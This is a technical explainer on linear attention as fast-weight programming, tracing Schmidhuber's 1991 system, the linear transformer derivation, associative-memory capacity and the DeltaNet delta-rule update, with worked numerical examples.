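# Linear attention as fast-weight programming, and the mesa-layer

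## Background: attention, weights that change, and least squares

Linear attention is a form of attention that needs less computation. Attention is the operation that neural networks called transformers use to draw on earlier parts of a text while they process the current part. Ordinary attention keeps a record of every earlier word, while linear attention keeps a single matrix of fixed size and updates it at each step. The weights of a neural network are matrices that multiply its inputs, so a linear attention layer is also a small network whose weights change as it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks of this kind in 1991, before transformers existed. The mesa-layer, which dates from 2023, also keeps a matrix but sets it at every step to the exact solution of a least-squares problem. The designs differ mainly in the formula that computes the new matrix from the old matrix and the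 newest word.

All of these models are sequence models, which take in items one at a time and produce an output after each. In a language model, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every possible next token. The loss at each step measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Some of the experiments that matter most for the mesa-layer use vectors of real numbers instead of tokens. In these, the model predicts the next vector, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors. Training in both settings uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

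### Softmax attention and its growing memory

The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. An attention layer receives a vector x_t for the token at step t and multiplies it by three learned matrices:

q_t = W_q x_t,  k_t = W_k x_t,  v_t = W_v x_t

The key k_t works as an address, the value v_t as the content filed under that address, and the query q_t as the address to read from. The layer compares the current query with every key so far by taking dot products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. It then returns a weighted average of the values:

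y_t = Σ_{i≤t} α_{t,i} v_i,  with α_{t,i} = exp(k_i·q_t / √d_k) / Σ_{j≤t} exp(k_j·q_t / √d_k)

Here d_k is the number of components in a key. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Exponentiation also magnifies the differences between scores, so one well-matched key can get nearly all the weight. Dividing the dot products by √d_k keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish.

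The sums stop at t because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token. Researchers call this causal attention. During training the whole text is available at once, so the software sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity. All positions can then go through the layer in parallel. A practical layer runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own three matrices.

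Any later query might match any earlier key, so the layer has to keep all the keys and values. In the 2017 model, each head used keys and values of 64 components, so it had to store 128 more numbers for every token, or 12.8 million after 100,000 tokens. By comparison, a 64-by-64 matrix has 4,096 entries, as many as the keys and values of 32 tokens. Step t also requires t comparisons, so the computation for a whole sequence grows with the square of its length. This mattered little to Vaswani and colleagues, who were translating sentences, usually shorter than the number of components in the model's vectors. With long documents, the comparisons become the largest part of the computation, and as Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, practical systems fix a maximum length and discard whatever falls outside it.

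### Storing pairs in a matrix

A matrix can hold key-value pairs without growing. The tool for this is the outer product v k^T, the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is component a of v times component b of k. Multiplying it by the key gives back the value, scaled by the squared length of the key:

(v k^T) k = (k·k) v

With a key of length 1 the value returns exactly. To store several pairs, add their outer products, Φ = Σ_i v_i k_i^T. Reading with one of the stored keys then gives

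Φ k_i = (k_i·k_i) v_i + Σ_{j≠i} (k_j·k_i) v_j

The first term is the value that belongs to the key. The second is interference from every other pair whose key overlaps with this one.

For example, suppose the values are single numbers, so that Φ is one row, and we store 5 under the key (1, 0) and 10 under the key (0, 1). The sum is Φ = (5, 10), and each key returns the value stored under it. If we change the second key to (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1 but has a dot product of 0.6 with the first, the sum becomes (11, 8). The first key then returns 11 instead of 5, and the second returns 13 instead of 10.

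Teuvo Kohonen described such a sum in 1972 as a correlation matrix memory, and *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) analyses its capacity. The number of pairs it can store depends on what counts as a successful read. Reading without interference requires orthogonal keys, meaning that their dot products are zero, and a space of d_k dimensions has room for only d_k such keys, as Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. Allowing approximate reads does not raise this limit by much. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates the noise relative to the signal at about N/d_k for N stored pairs, which again puts the useful maximum near d_k.

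*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) gives a higher figure. A d-by-d matrix can store close to d² associations, up to logarithmic factors, if the vectors are random and each input has its own output. The capacity is higher because the retrieved value only has to be closer to the right token than to any other in a fixed list, so retrieval can tolerate a fair amount of noise. That criterion suits the last step of a language model. Inside the network, where the retrieved vector goes straight into further computation, the stricter limit is probably the safer guide.

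### Slow weights and fast weights

In an ordinary network, the weights stay fixed after training, and only the activations, the numbers that pass through the network, vary with the input. A conventional recurrent network stores its memory of a sequence in a vector of activations. If the memory is instead a matrix, and the layer computes its output by multiplying a query with that matrix, then the memory acts as a weight matrix that lasts for one sequence.

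Slow weights are the ordinary parameters, such as W_q, W_k and W_v, which change only during training. Fast weights are the entries of the matrix Φ_t, which changes at every step of a sequence and produces that step's output. Training affects Φ_t only through the slow weights. It differentiates the loss through the whole chain of changes to Φ_t and adjusts the slow weights until the keys, values and queries they produce make the fast weights useful. A fast-weight programmer is a system in which slow weights, learned by gradient descent, produce the changes to fast weights.

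Neural network researchers had combined fast and slow weights before 1991. In 1987, for instance, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut studied a network whose effective weights were the sum of a fast set and a slow set, but one learning algorithm trained both, at different learning rates. According to Schlag and colleagues, no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent to compute the changes to its own or another network's fast weights. The older matrix memories were similarly limited because their designers supplied both the patterns and the rule for associating them.

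### In-context learning

A trained transformer has no such matrix built into its design, and its weights do not change during use. Its predictions still tend to improve over the course of a document. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that, for a model of a given size, the loss falls as a power law in the token's position, quickly at first and then more slowly. In this report, a model learns in context if its prediction error falls as the context grows, which we can measure.

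Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the test into a score: the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means more in-context learning. They called the two positions somewhat arbitrary and reported that other choices did not change their conclusions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) still uses this measure, with the sign reversed. It also compares the drop in loss from early to late tokens separately from the loss on late tokens, because a model can predict late tokens better than another model simply by predicting all tokens better.

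Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean picking up a task from a few worked examples. For instance, a prompt might pair "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then give "goodbye" for the model to translate. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) treat this as one part of a much broader range. They argue that any kind of sequence in which context helps prediction can lead to some in-context learning. Their simplest case is a network that receives a vector and has to reproduce it after a delay. After training on enough vectors, the network can also reproduce vectors that weren't in its training data. To exclude trivial cases, such as a memorized fixed sequence, they compare the best predictor that sees the context with the best one that sees only the current item and its position.

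Whether the loss declines with position depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found the same kind of decline for language and for video frames, but not for images generated pixel by pixel, where the loss is highest at the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. The test also doesn't identify the mechanism. A model could pass it by storing a table of pairs, keeping a running tally of word frequencies, or refitting a regression at every step. Deciding between these mechanisms requires a precise statement of what each would compute.

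### Least squares for a linear map

Filing values under keys is a regression problem. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, put it in two steps: memorising means fitting a function that maps each key to its value, and retrieving means applying that function to a query. If the function is a matrix Φ, the natural measure of fit after t pairs is the sum of squared errors:

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ_{i≤t} ‖v_i − Φ k_i‖²

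This is an inner objective, a loss on the pairs in the current sequence which the fast weights are to reduce. It is separate from the training loss, which shapes the slow weights. Its gradient is Σ_i (Φ k_i − v_i) k_i^T, so one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

Φ_new = Φ + η Σ_{i≤t} (v_i − Φ k_i) k_i^T

In each gradient step, every pair contributes the outer product of its current error with its key. If Φ starts at 0, each initial error is the value v_i, so the first step with η = 1 gives Σ_i v_i k_i^T. This is the associative memory's sum of outer products, so simple storage is one step of gradient descent on the least-squares problem.

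One step is usually too few to reach the best matrix. In the example with overlapping keys, the best matrix is (5, 8.75), which returns the targets, 5 and 10, exactly. The first step gives (11, 8), which returns 11 and 13, and the second gives (3.2, 5.6), which returns 3.2 and 6.4. The first overshoots the targets and the second undershoots them, but each step cuts the remaining distance to the best matrix by 40 per cent.

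There is a formula that gets there at once. Let K_t and V_t be the matrices whose columns are the keys and values up to step t. Setting the gradient to zero and solving for Φ gives

Φ = V_t K_t^T (K_t K_t^T)^{-1}

V_t K_t^T is again the sum of outer products. The inverse corrects it for overlap among the keys. K_t K_t^T records how the components of the keys vary together, and when the keys average to zero it is proportional to their covariance matrix. If there are d_k keys, all orthogonal and of length 1, K_t K_t^T is the identity matrix and no correction is needed. Otherwise, as Wang and colleagues observe, recall is worse with the sum alone because it ignores the covariance. The exact answer requires inverting a d_k-by-d_k matrix at every step, which is a large part of why people use rules that need less computation.

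The inverse does not always exist. Early in a sequence there are fewer pairs than key dimensions, and infinitely many matrices fit them perfectly. The usual remedy is a regulariser, a penalty on large weights. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, add ‖Φ‖²/(2λ) to the loss, where ‖Φ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the solution becomes

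Φ = V_t K_t^T (K_t K_t^T + (1/λ) I)^{-1}

For any positive λ this inverse exists and the solution is unique. The strength of the penalty is 1/λ, so a small λ means a strong regulariser, the opposite of the convention in many textbooks. With 1/λ = 0.1 the example returns about 5.06 and 9.06, both slightly wrong. This loss of accuracy can be worthwhile when the data are noisy, because a matrix that reproduces every stored value exactly also reproduces the noise. Statistically, the penalty corresponds to a prior belief that the entries of Φ follow a normal distribution around zero.

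### Notation

The literature writes the fast weights variously as W, M, S or Φ. The symbols below hold throughout, whatever letters a source uses.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_t | the vector for the token at step t |
| k_t, v_t, q_t | key, value and query: three learned linear projections of x_t |
| K_t, V_t | matrices whose columns are the keys and values up to step t |
| Φ_t | the fast weights after step t |
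| β_t | write strength, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the new write |
| γ_t | forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the old content |
| 1/λ | strength of the regulariser |

An update rule is the formula that turns Φ_{t-1} and the new key and value into Φ_t. The model computes β_t and γ_t from each token. Irie and Gershman note that recent versions often let β_t go as high as 2.

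The simplest update rule, used in the 1991 system and in linear attention, adds v_t k_t^T to the matrix regardless of what the matrix already returns for k_t. DeltaNet, from 2021, uses an error-correcting rule that writes only the difference between v_t and the value the matrix returns for k_t. People chose both rules by hand, but other networks learn the rule or change it as they run. The mesa-layer computes the exact regularised least-squares solution over all key-value pairs so far. Its inventors adopted this computation after finding approximations to it in transformers trained only to predict the next token.

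## The 1991 fast-weight programmer and its equivalence to linear attention

Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that the connections of a neural network should change quickly during use, as well as slowly during learning. In his scheme, the effective weight of a connection is the product of a slow part and a fast part. One use of the scheme was to bind properties together. Units for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" can represent that all four properties are present, but they cannot alone represent that the square is the red one. Jerome Feldman's "dynamic connections" of 1982 served similar purposes.

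In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) added the two parts of each weight instead of multiplying them, and made the fast part decay by 1 per cent after every update. They trained a network on 100 random pairs of ten-bit vectors until it reproduced them all, then on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on only ten of the old pairs, its memory of the other 90 at first improved almost as much as its memory of those ten. The network had spread each pair over many connections, so correcting a few pairs pushed all the weights back towards their earlier values. The fast weights held this correction for a while and then decayed, which restored the network's memory of the new pairs. But one learning algorithm changed both sets of weights, so no part of the network computed the changes to the fast weights.

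### A network that writes another network's weights

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, used a second network for this. A slow network S receives the input x_t and produces changes to the weights of a fast network F. Neither network has loops, so only the fast weights carry information from one step to the next. If F has a single layer, it first computes the output from the fast weights as they stand, y_t = Φ_{t-1} x_t. S then computes a change ΔΦ_t, and the system applies it:

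Φ_t = σ(Φ_{t-1} + ΔΦ_t)

Here σ is a function that keeps the weights within bounds.

The simplest design gives S one output unit for every fast weight. This requires many units, since an F with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 weights. Schmidhuber's alternative gives S one output unit for each input and each output of F, 128 in all, and changes each weight by the product of the activations for the input and output it connects. If the vector k_t holds the activations for F's inputs and v_t holds those for its outputs, the change is the outer product ΔΦ_t = v_t k_t^T. This design needs fewer output units, but S can no longer change each weight independently.

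Training S means differentiating F's error through the whole chain of writes, and Schmidhuber described two ways to compute the exact gradient. One updates the gradient as the sequence runs, but it must store a number for every pair of a slow weight and a fast weight. His experiments needed a few dozen of these numbers, but one attention head with 64-component keys, values and queries, in a model with 512-component token vectors, would need about 400 million. The other method stores the activations for the whole sequence and works backwards through them, which is closer to how people train such models now.

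Klaus Bergner, a student at the Technical University of Munich, ran two experiments. In the first, F received a random stream of the symbols A, B and C. It had to switch its output on at the first B after an A and keep it off at all other times. Any number of steps could separate the A from the B, and Bergner never reset the networks. F had three inputs and one output, so it had three fast weights. The task counted as solved once the error had stayed within 0.05 for 100 steps in a row. The system solved it within 300 steps with one output of S per fast weight, and within 800 with the outer product. At this size the outer product saves no output units, since it needs four instead of three.

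In the second experiment, the system had to remember where a driver had parked. S received the name of one of three parking slots for a single step, along with three random distractor inputs. F had to produce the right slot when queried, an unpredictable number of steps later. The system learned this within 6,000 steps, using one output per fast weight. Schmidhuber gave no outer-product result for this task, so his 1991 evidence for the outer product is a single task with three fast weights. It shows that gradient descent can train such a system, but not how the system behaves when it has many pairs to store.

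*Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) presented the two-network design as an alternative to recurrent networks. *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables* (Schmidhuber, 1993) presented a recurrent version. The ratio compares what a network has to learn with what it can use as memory. A fully recurrent network with H units has on the order of H² trained weights but only H activations that change during a sequence. If the weights also change during the sequence, the memory grows as H² too. The 1993 paper described reading from fast weights as "internal spotlights of attention", more than twenty years before attention became a standard part of neural networks.

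### Fast weights as attention to the past

The explicit link to attention came from Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*. They added a fast matrix to a recurrent network and wrote the network's own hidden vector h_t, its vector of activations, into the matrix at each step:

Φ_t = γ Φ_{t-1} + η h_t h_t^T

In most of their experiments γ was 0.95 and η was 0.5, so the contribution of any one step halved about every 14 steps. If the matrix starts at zero, multiplying it by a vector h gives

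Φ_t h = η Σ_{i≤t} γ^{t-i} (h_i·h) h_i

The right-hand side is a form of attention without softmax. It sums all the earlier hidden vectors, each weighted by its dot product with h and by its age. The hidden vectors serve as keys, values and queries. The network repeats the read several times within each step, which pulls h towards the past vectors it most resembles.

Ba and colleagues used this equation in the opposite direction from linear attention, replacing the matrix with stored vectors. When a sequence had fewer steps than the hidden vector had components, keeping the old vectors and comparing against them was more efficient than building the matrix. This also let them train on batches of sequences, which would have been very resource-intensive with a separate weight matrix for each sequence.

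Ba and colleagues' clearest test used strings such as "c9k8j3f1", made of letters paired with digits, followed by one of the letters. The network had to return that letter's digit. With 20 hidden units, the network with fast weights got 1.8 per cent wrong, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, got 60.8 per cent wrong. With 50 units the error rates were 0 and 1.9 per cent, and with 100 units neither network made errors. The fast matrix helped when the ordinary state was too small for the task. Ba and colleagues described the task as very well suited to their method.

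### The derivation, line by line

A transformer layer has separate keys, values and queries. For this case Schlag and colleagues derived the equivalence in a few lines. Leaving out the division by √d_k, softmax attention in matrix form is

y_t = V_t softmax(K_t^T q_t)

K_t^T q_t is a column of t numbers, the dot products of the query with every key so far. Now remove the softmax:

y_t = V_t (K_t^T q_t)

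With nothing between the two multiplications, we can do them in the other order, because matrix multiplication is associative:

y_t = (V_t K_t^T) q_t

V_t has t columns and K_t^T has t rows, so t drops out of the size of the product. With values and keys of 64 components, V_t K_t^T is a 64-by-64 matrix after ten tokens and also after ten million. Written column by column, it is the sum of outer products from the associative memory:

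Φ_t = V_t K_t^T = Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_i^T

Only the last term of the sum is new at step t, so the layer can update the matrix it already has:

Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T,  y_t = Φ_t q_t,  with Φ_0 = 0

This additive rule gives the same outputs as attention without softmax at every step of every sequence, apart from rounding. With softmax, the derivation fails at the first line, because the softmax must be computed over all t scores before the values are multiplied in.

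The two forms require different amounts of computation. With 64-component keys and values, attention without softmax takes 128t multiplications at step t, half for the dot products and half for the weighted sum. The matrix form takes 8,192 at every step, half to write to the matrix and half to read from it. The counts are equal at the 64th token, and by the 10,000th the attention form takes about 150 times as many multiplications as the matrix form. The attention form is useful for parallel training, and the matrix form for generating text one token at a time.

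*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) applied the same identity outside sequence models, to ordinary linear layers. For each training example, gradient descent adds to the weights the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. The trained layer's output is therefore the output of its initial weights plus unnormalised attention over every training example, with the old inputs as keys and the error signals as values. This form stores every key and value from training, but it performs no better than the original layer because the two compute the same output. Irie and colleagues concluded that a memory which grows with every event isn't necessarily better than one of fixed size. Storing more keys and values helps only if the retrieval method is powerful enough to pick out individual entries, which a plain dot product is not.

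### Feature maps and the normalising vector

Simply deleting the softmax has side effects. The attention weights can become negative, and they no longer add up to one. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, avoided both problems by replacing the exponential with another measure of similarity. They started from a general form of attention:

y_t = Σ_{i≤t} sim(q_t, k_i) v_i / Σ_{j≤t} sim(q_t, k_j)

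Softmax attention uses the similarity sim(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d_k). Suppose instead that the similarity is a dot product φ(k)·φ(q), where the feature map φ turns each vector into another, possibly longer one. For example, in two dimensions, φ(x) = (x_1², √2 x_1 x_2, x_2²) gives φ(k)·φ(q) = (k·q)².

The query then factors out of both sums. What remains is a matrix for the numerator and a vector z_t for the denominator:

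Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} + v_t φ(k_t)^T

z_t = z_{t-1} + φ(k_t)

y_t = Φ_t φ(q_t) / (z_t·φ(q_t))

This is the linear transformer. The matrix follows the same additive rule, with φ(k_t) in place of k_t. The normalising vector z_t is the sum of the mapped keys. Its dot product with the mapped query is the total similarity, and dividing by this total makes the attention weights add up to one.

For φ, Katharopoulos and colleagues applied a simple function to each component: x + 1 if x is positive and e^x otherwise. Its values are always positive, which keeps the attention weights positive. They preferred it to the more common rectifier, which sets negative numbers to zero, because the rectifier's gradient is zero for negative inputs. Standard software would store the matrix Φ_t for every step to compute gradients during training. To save this memory, they worked out the gradients by hand as running sums,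 one that goes forward through the sequence for the queries and one that goes backward for the keys and values.

Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that linear transformers performed similarly to softmax transformers on image generation and speech recognition, and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. But Irie and Gershman write that the linear transformer largely lags behind the softmax version in practice. Schlag and colleagues found a modest gap in English-to-German translation. The softmax transformer scored 27.7 and the linear transformer 26.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations.

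Because φ is positive, the components of the normalising vector only grow, and Schlag and colleagues warned that this can make the computation unstable. According to Irie and Gershman, later work has shown that linear transformers perform well without this normalisation.

### Why softmax attention has no finite matrix

The exponential is also a measure of similarity, so we might hope to find a feature map for it and run softmax attention as a recurrence too. Its power series shows what goes wrong:

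exp(k·q) = 1 + k·q + (k·q)²/2 + (k·q)³/6 + …

Each power of the dot product has its own feature map, and the maps for higher powers are much longer. For keys with 64 components, the first power needs 64 features, the second 2,080, the third 45,760 and the fourth 766,480. The series has infinitely many terms, so the complete map is infinitely long.

Any map that reproduces the exponential exactly needs at least as many features as there are distinct keys. Suppose n different vectors serve as both keys and queries, and their similarities are written in an n-by-n table. If the similarity comes from a map with C features, the rank of the table (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most C. For the exponential, the rank is n, however large n is, so C must be at least n. A matrix of that size grows with the sequence, just as the list of keys does.

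Katharopoulos and colleagues noted that their recurrence covers softmax attention in theory if the state can be infinitely large, and their title applies to ordinary transformers in that sense. In practice, people approximate the softmax with a finite state. Krzysztof Choromanski and colleagues did this with the Performer, whose feature map multiplies the key by randomly drawn vectors and exponentiates the results. The match to the softmax becomes exact only as the number of random vectors goes to infinity. In Schlag and colleagues' translation test, the Performer scored 24.4 with 64 features, well below the much simpler map of Katharopoulos and colleagues. With 512 features it reached 27.7, level with the softmax transformer, but needed a matrix eight times as large.

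### What differs from the 1991 system

Schlag and colleagues call linear transformers and the fast-weight programmers of the early 1990s equivalent "apart from normalisation". Both use the same outer-product write, but linear transformers differ in several other ways from the system that Schmidhuber tested in 1991.

One is the function σ. It can be any differentiable function in the 1991 description, so plain addition is allowed, and Schlag and colleagues use that case in their derivation. But both of the 1991 experiments passed every fast weight through an S-shaped curve at each step:

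w_new = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 (w_old + Δw − 0.5)))

This keeps the weights between 0 and 1 and also pushes each one towards 0 or 1. If a weight is at 0.6 and S writes nothing further, the next three steps take it to 0.73, 0.91 and 0.98. A weight that starts at 0.4 moves towards 0 in the same way. Each weight therefore works like a switch, which suits a task about whether an A has occurred since the last B. The derivation also fails, because the matrix is no longer a sum of outer products that can be regrouped.

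The two systems also differ in how they read and initialize the fast weights. In 1991 the fast network received its input directly, whereas linear attention first multiplies x_t by a learned matrix W_q to get a query. This lets the model read from an address unrelated to the one it is writing to. The 1991 network also produced its output before the write, so the current pair could not affect the current output. Linear attention writes first, which adds the term (k_t·q_t) v_t to the output. S set the initial fast weights in the 1991 system, while linear attention starts from zero.

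None of these changes is hard to make, and a reader of the 1991 paper could have built an unnormalised linear attention layer from it. But Schmidhuber did not test that layer in 1991, and results from one system may not hold for the other.

### The question of priority

The algebra holds regardless of who published it first, but the claim of priority needs historical evidence, and much of the case for it comes from people with a personal connection to the work. Schmidhuber co-authored both the paper by Schlag and colleagues that claims priority for his 1991 system and the 2022 paper on the dual form. Kazuki Irie co-authored both papers and the later review with Gershman.

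In the 1991 paper, Schmidhuber described his general update equation as essentially identical to one that Knut Möller and Sebastian Thrun had published in 1990. The new part, he claimed, was an exact gradient-descent method for this kind of architecture when inputs and outputs vary over time.

Ba and colleagues divided the credit differently. They credited Hinton and Plaut with the idea of using fast weights for recursion, and Schmidhuber with pointing out in 1993 that such a system could learn end to end, but added that neither had implemented this kind of recursion. "Recursion" has a narrow meaning here. Hinton and Plaut had in mind a network that interrupts one procedure, runs another in the same units, and then restores the first from its fast weights. This account is compatible with that of Schlag and colleagues, because the 1991 experiments trained working fast-weight systems, but not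 to do this.

The matrix algebra is older than any of these systems. In 1964, Mark Aizerman, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer showed that a perceptron, an early one-layer network, can be written either with a weight vector or as a weighted comparison with its training examples. Irie and colleagues say that none of the mathematics in their paper is new and trace it to that work. Irie and Gershman credit Katharopoulos and colleagues with deriving the recurrent form of the linear transformer, but note that Ba and colleagues had used the same derivation four years earlier. The link between fast weights and linear transformers was still not common knowledge after 2021. In a 2022 paper, Hinton asked whether fast weights could mimic a simplified transformer on sequential data. Irie and Gershman reply that they can, citing the 2021 derivation.

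The evidence supports the claim that in 1991 Schmidhuber used gradient descent to train one network to write outer products into the weights of another. This is a real precedent for linear attention, but a much weaker one for the 2017 transformer, which depends on the softmax. The mathematical equivalence does not show that the transformer's designers drew on the earlier work.

### Capacity and interference

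The equivalence is useful because it lets us apply what we know about associative memories to linear attention. When the additive rule writes a new pair (k_t, v_t), the value returned for an older key k_i changes by (k_t·k_i) v_t, so the older value is preserved only if the two keys are orthogonal. At most d_k keys can be mutually orthogonal, so in a sequence longer than d_k, some new writes must change the values returned for older keys. The rule also cannot remove old values, so if a key of length 1 recurs with a new value, the matrix returns the sum of the old and new values.

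Schlag and colleagues tested this limit. They gave models a series of random key-value pairs, with each key appearing once, and then asked for one of the values. The keys had 64 components, and the number of pairs ranged from 20 to 600. Linear attention with the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues began to make errors at about 60 pairs, close to the predicted limit of 64. Softmax attention did better than every linear version, but it too had trouble converging with more than 500 keys.

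The linear model got somewhat surprisingly close to 64. A feature map with only positive outputs can never make two keys exactly orthogonal, because every term in their dot product is positive. But the map's outputs are close to zero for large negative inputs, and the model in this test learned its own keys, so it could reduce the overlap by making most components of each key strongly negative.

A longer feature map raises the limit. Schlag and colleagues proposed one that multiplies rectified components of the key in pairs. In two dimensions it has four outputs, one for each quadrant, and a key makes only its own quadrant's output positive. Four keys in different quadrants therefore become orthogonal, whereas the plane itself has room for only two orthogonal keys. For keys of 64 components, versions of this map with 128, 256 and 384 outputs started to fail as the number of key-value pairs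 approached the number of outputs. The Performer, which uses random features, never reached zero error. Larger maps need larger matrices and still fail when there are enough pairs.

Ordinary networks suffer from the same kind of interference. When Irie and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, its accuracy at recognising digits fell from 97 to 45 per cent. The attention form of its layers still stored all the digit examples, but new digit images also matched many of the clothing examples, and these pulled the output towards the wrong answer.

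The number of dimensions limits how many patterns a memory can store, and the update rule determines how close it comes to that limit. According to Ba and colleagues, Hopfield networks, an older design that also stores patterns by adding outer products, hold only about 0.15N binary vectors in N dimensions. Rules that correct errors over repeated passes use the weights much more efficiently. Ba and colleagues still chose the outer product because simplicity mattered more to them than capacity.

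An example with two pairs shows how the additive rule can fail even when there is enough room. Take the same overlapping keys as in the background section, with new values. The first key, k_1 = (1, 0), has the value 1, and the second, k_2 = (0.6, 0.8), has the value 0. Starting from Φ_0 = (0, 0), the two writes give

Φ_1 = (0, 0) + 1 · (1, 0) = (1, 0)

Φ_2 = (1, 0) + 0 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0)

Reading at k_1 correctly returns 1, but reading at k_2 returns 0.6 instead of 0. The second write changed nothing, and repeating it would not help, because an outer product with a value of zero is a matrix of zeros.

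Normalisation doesn't solve the problem. The dot products here are all positive, so we can leave the keys as they are and use z_2 = k_1 + k_2 = (1.6, 0.8). The reads become 1/1.6 = 0.625 at k_1 and 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 at k_2, so now both are wrong. Softmax attention is no better with the original queries, returning 0.57 and 0.43. If the queries are ten times as long, it returns 0.94 and 0.06, because the exponential magnifies the difference between the scores. Longer queries don't change the normalised linear reads, because the factor of ten cancels between numerator and denominator.

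Yet the matrix (1, −0.75) would return exactly 1 at the first key and 0 at the second. The additive rule doesn't produce this matrix because it writes to each key without accounting for what the matrix already returns there.

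## DeltaNet: writing only the error

Schlag and colleagues proposed that the layer should read the matrix before writing to it. The layer then writes only the difference between the right value for the new key and the value the matrix returns, so it writes nothing if the two already match. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published this rule in 1960 as a way to train simple networks. It is called the delta rule because "delta" stands for the difference between the target and the output. A linear attention model that uses it is called a DeltaNet. Several very large language models now use a later version with a forget gate in about three-quarters of their attention layers.

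### The update, step by step

For each token, the layer computes a key, a value and a query as before, and one extra number, the write strength:

β_t = sigmoid(W_β x_t)

W_β is a learned matrix with a single row, and the sigmoid function squeezes its output into the range between 0 and 1. The layer then reads the value that the matrix currently returns for the new key:

v_old = Φ_{t-1} k_t

It mixes this with the new value, in proportions set by the write strength:

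v_new = β_t v_t + (1 − β_t) v_old

Finally, it removes the old value from the matrix and writes the mixture in its place:

Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} − v_old k_t^T + v_new k_t^T

If we substitute the formula for v_new, most of the v_old terms cancel, leaving

Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} + β_t (v_t − Φ_{t-1} k_t) k_t^T

The output is y_t = Φ_t q_t, as in linear attention. When the key has length 1, reading at k_t immediately after the write returns v_new. With β_t = 1 the new value replaces the old one, and with β_t = 0 the matrix does not change.

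Writing only the error fixes the problem of repeated keys. Suppose the layer stores 1 under the key (1, 0) and later stores 3 under the same key. The additive rule then returns 4, while the delta rule with β = 1 returns 3.

### The same rule as gradient descent

The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent. Let the inner objective be the squared error on the latest pair alone:

ℓ_t(Φ) = ½ ‖v_t − Φ k_t‖²

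The gradient of the loss ½‖v_t − Φ k_t‖² with respect to Φ is −(v_t − Φ k_t) k_t^T. One gradient descent step of size β_t from Φ_{t-1} gives exactly the delta rule. Signal processing engineers have long used the same procedure, which they call least mean squares.

The additive rule is a gradient step too, but on a different loss:

ℓ_t(Φ) = −v_t^T Φ k_t

This loss is the negative dot product of the target and the returned value. Its gradient is −v_t k_t^T, so a step of size 1 adds v_t k_t^T to the matrix. Φ does not appear in this gradient, so the additive rule makes the same write whatever the matrix already returns. The loss also has no minimum, since it keeps falling as the returned value grows in the direction of v_t. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, suggest this as an intuitive reason why linear attention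 retrieves less accurately than DeltaNet. The gradient of the squared error, by contrast, is large when the error is large and zero when the returned value is correct.

This is consistent with the earlier account of simple storage as a first gradient step on the squared error, because the two losses have the same gradient when Φ = 0. The two rules differ only once Φ is nonzero.

Training determines W_k, W_v, W_q and W_β, so the model learns what to use as an address, what to store there and how strongly to write. The designers fixed the form of the rule, including its use of only the latest pair. The write strength depends on x_t and does not depend directly on Φ or the size of the error. In the first layer, x_t describes only the current token, but in higher layers it also carries information from earlier tokens.

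### What a new write does to an old one

We can now continue the worked example, in which k_1 = (1, 0) has the value 1 and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0. Let β = 1. The first write goes into an empty matrix, so it gives Φ_1 = (1, 0), as the additive rule did. Reading at k_2 then returns 0.6 instead of 0, an error of −0.6, and the second write is

Φ_2 = (1, 0) − 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

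At k_2 the matrix now returns 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, which is correct. But at k_1 it returns 0.64 instead of 1. The new write has damaged the old one, because a change along k_2 is also partly a change along k_1.

A smaller write strength does less damage to the first association but corrects less of the new error. With β = 0.5 for the second write, the matrix is (0.82, −0.24), which returns 0.82 at k_1 and 0.3 at k_2. No value of β makes both reads correct, because the read at k_1 is right only when β = 0, which leaves the read at k_2 wrong.

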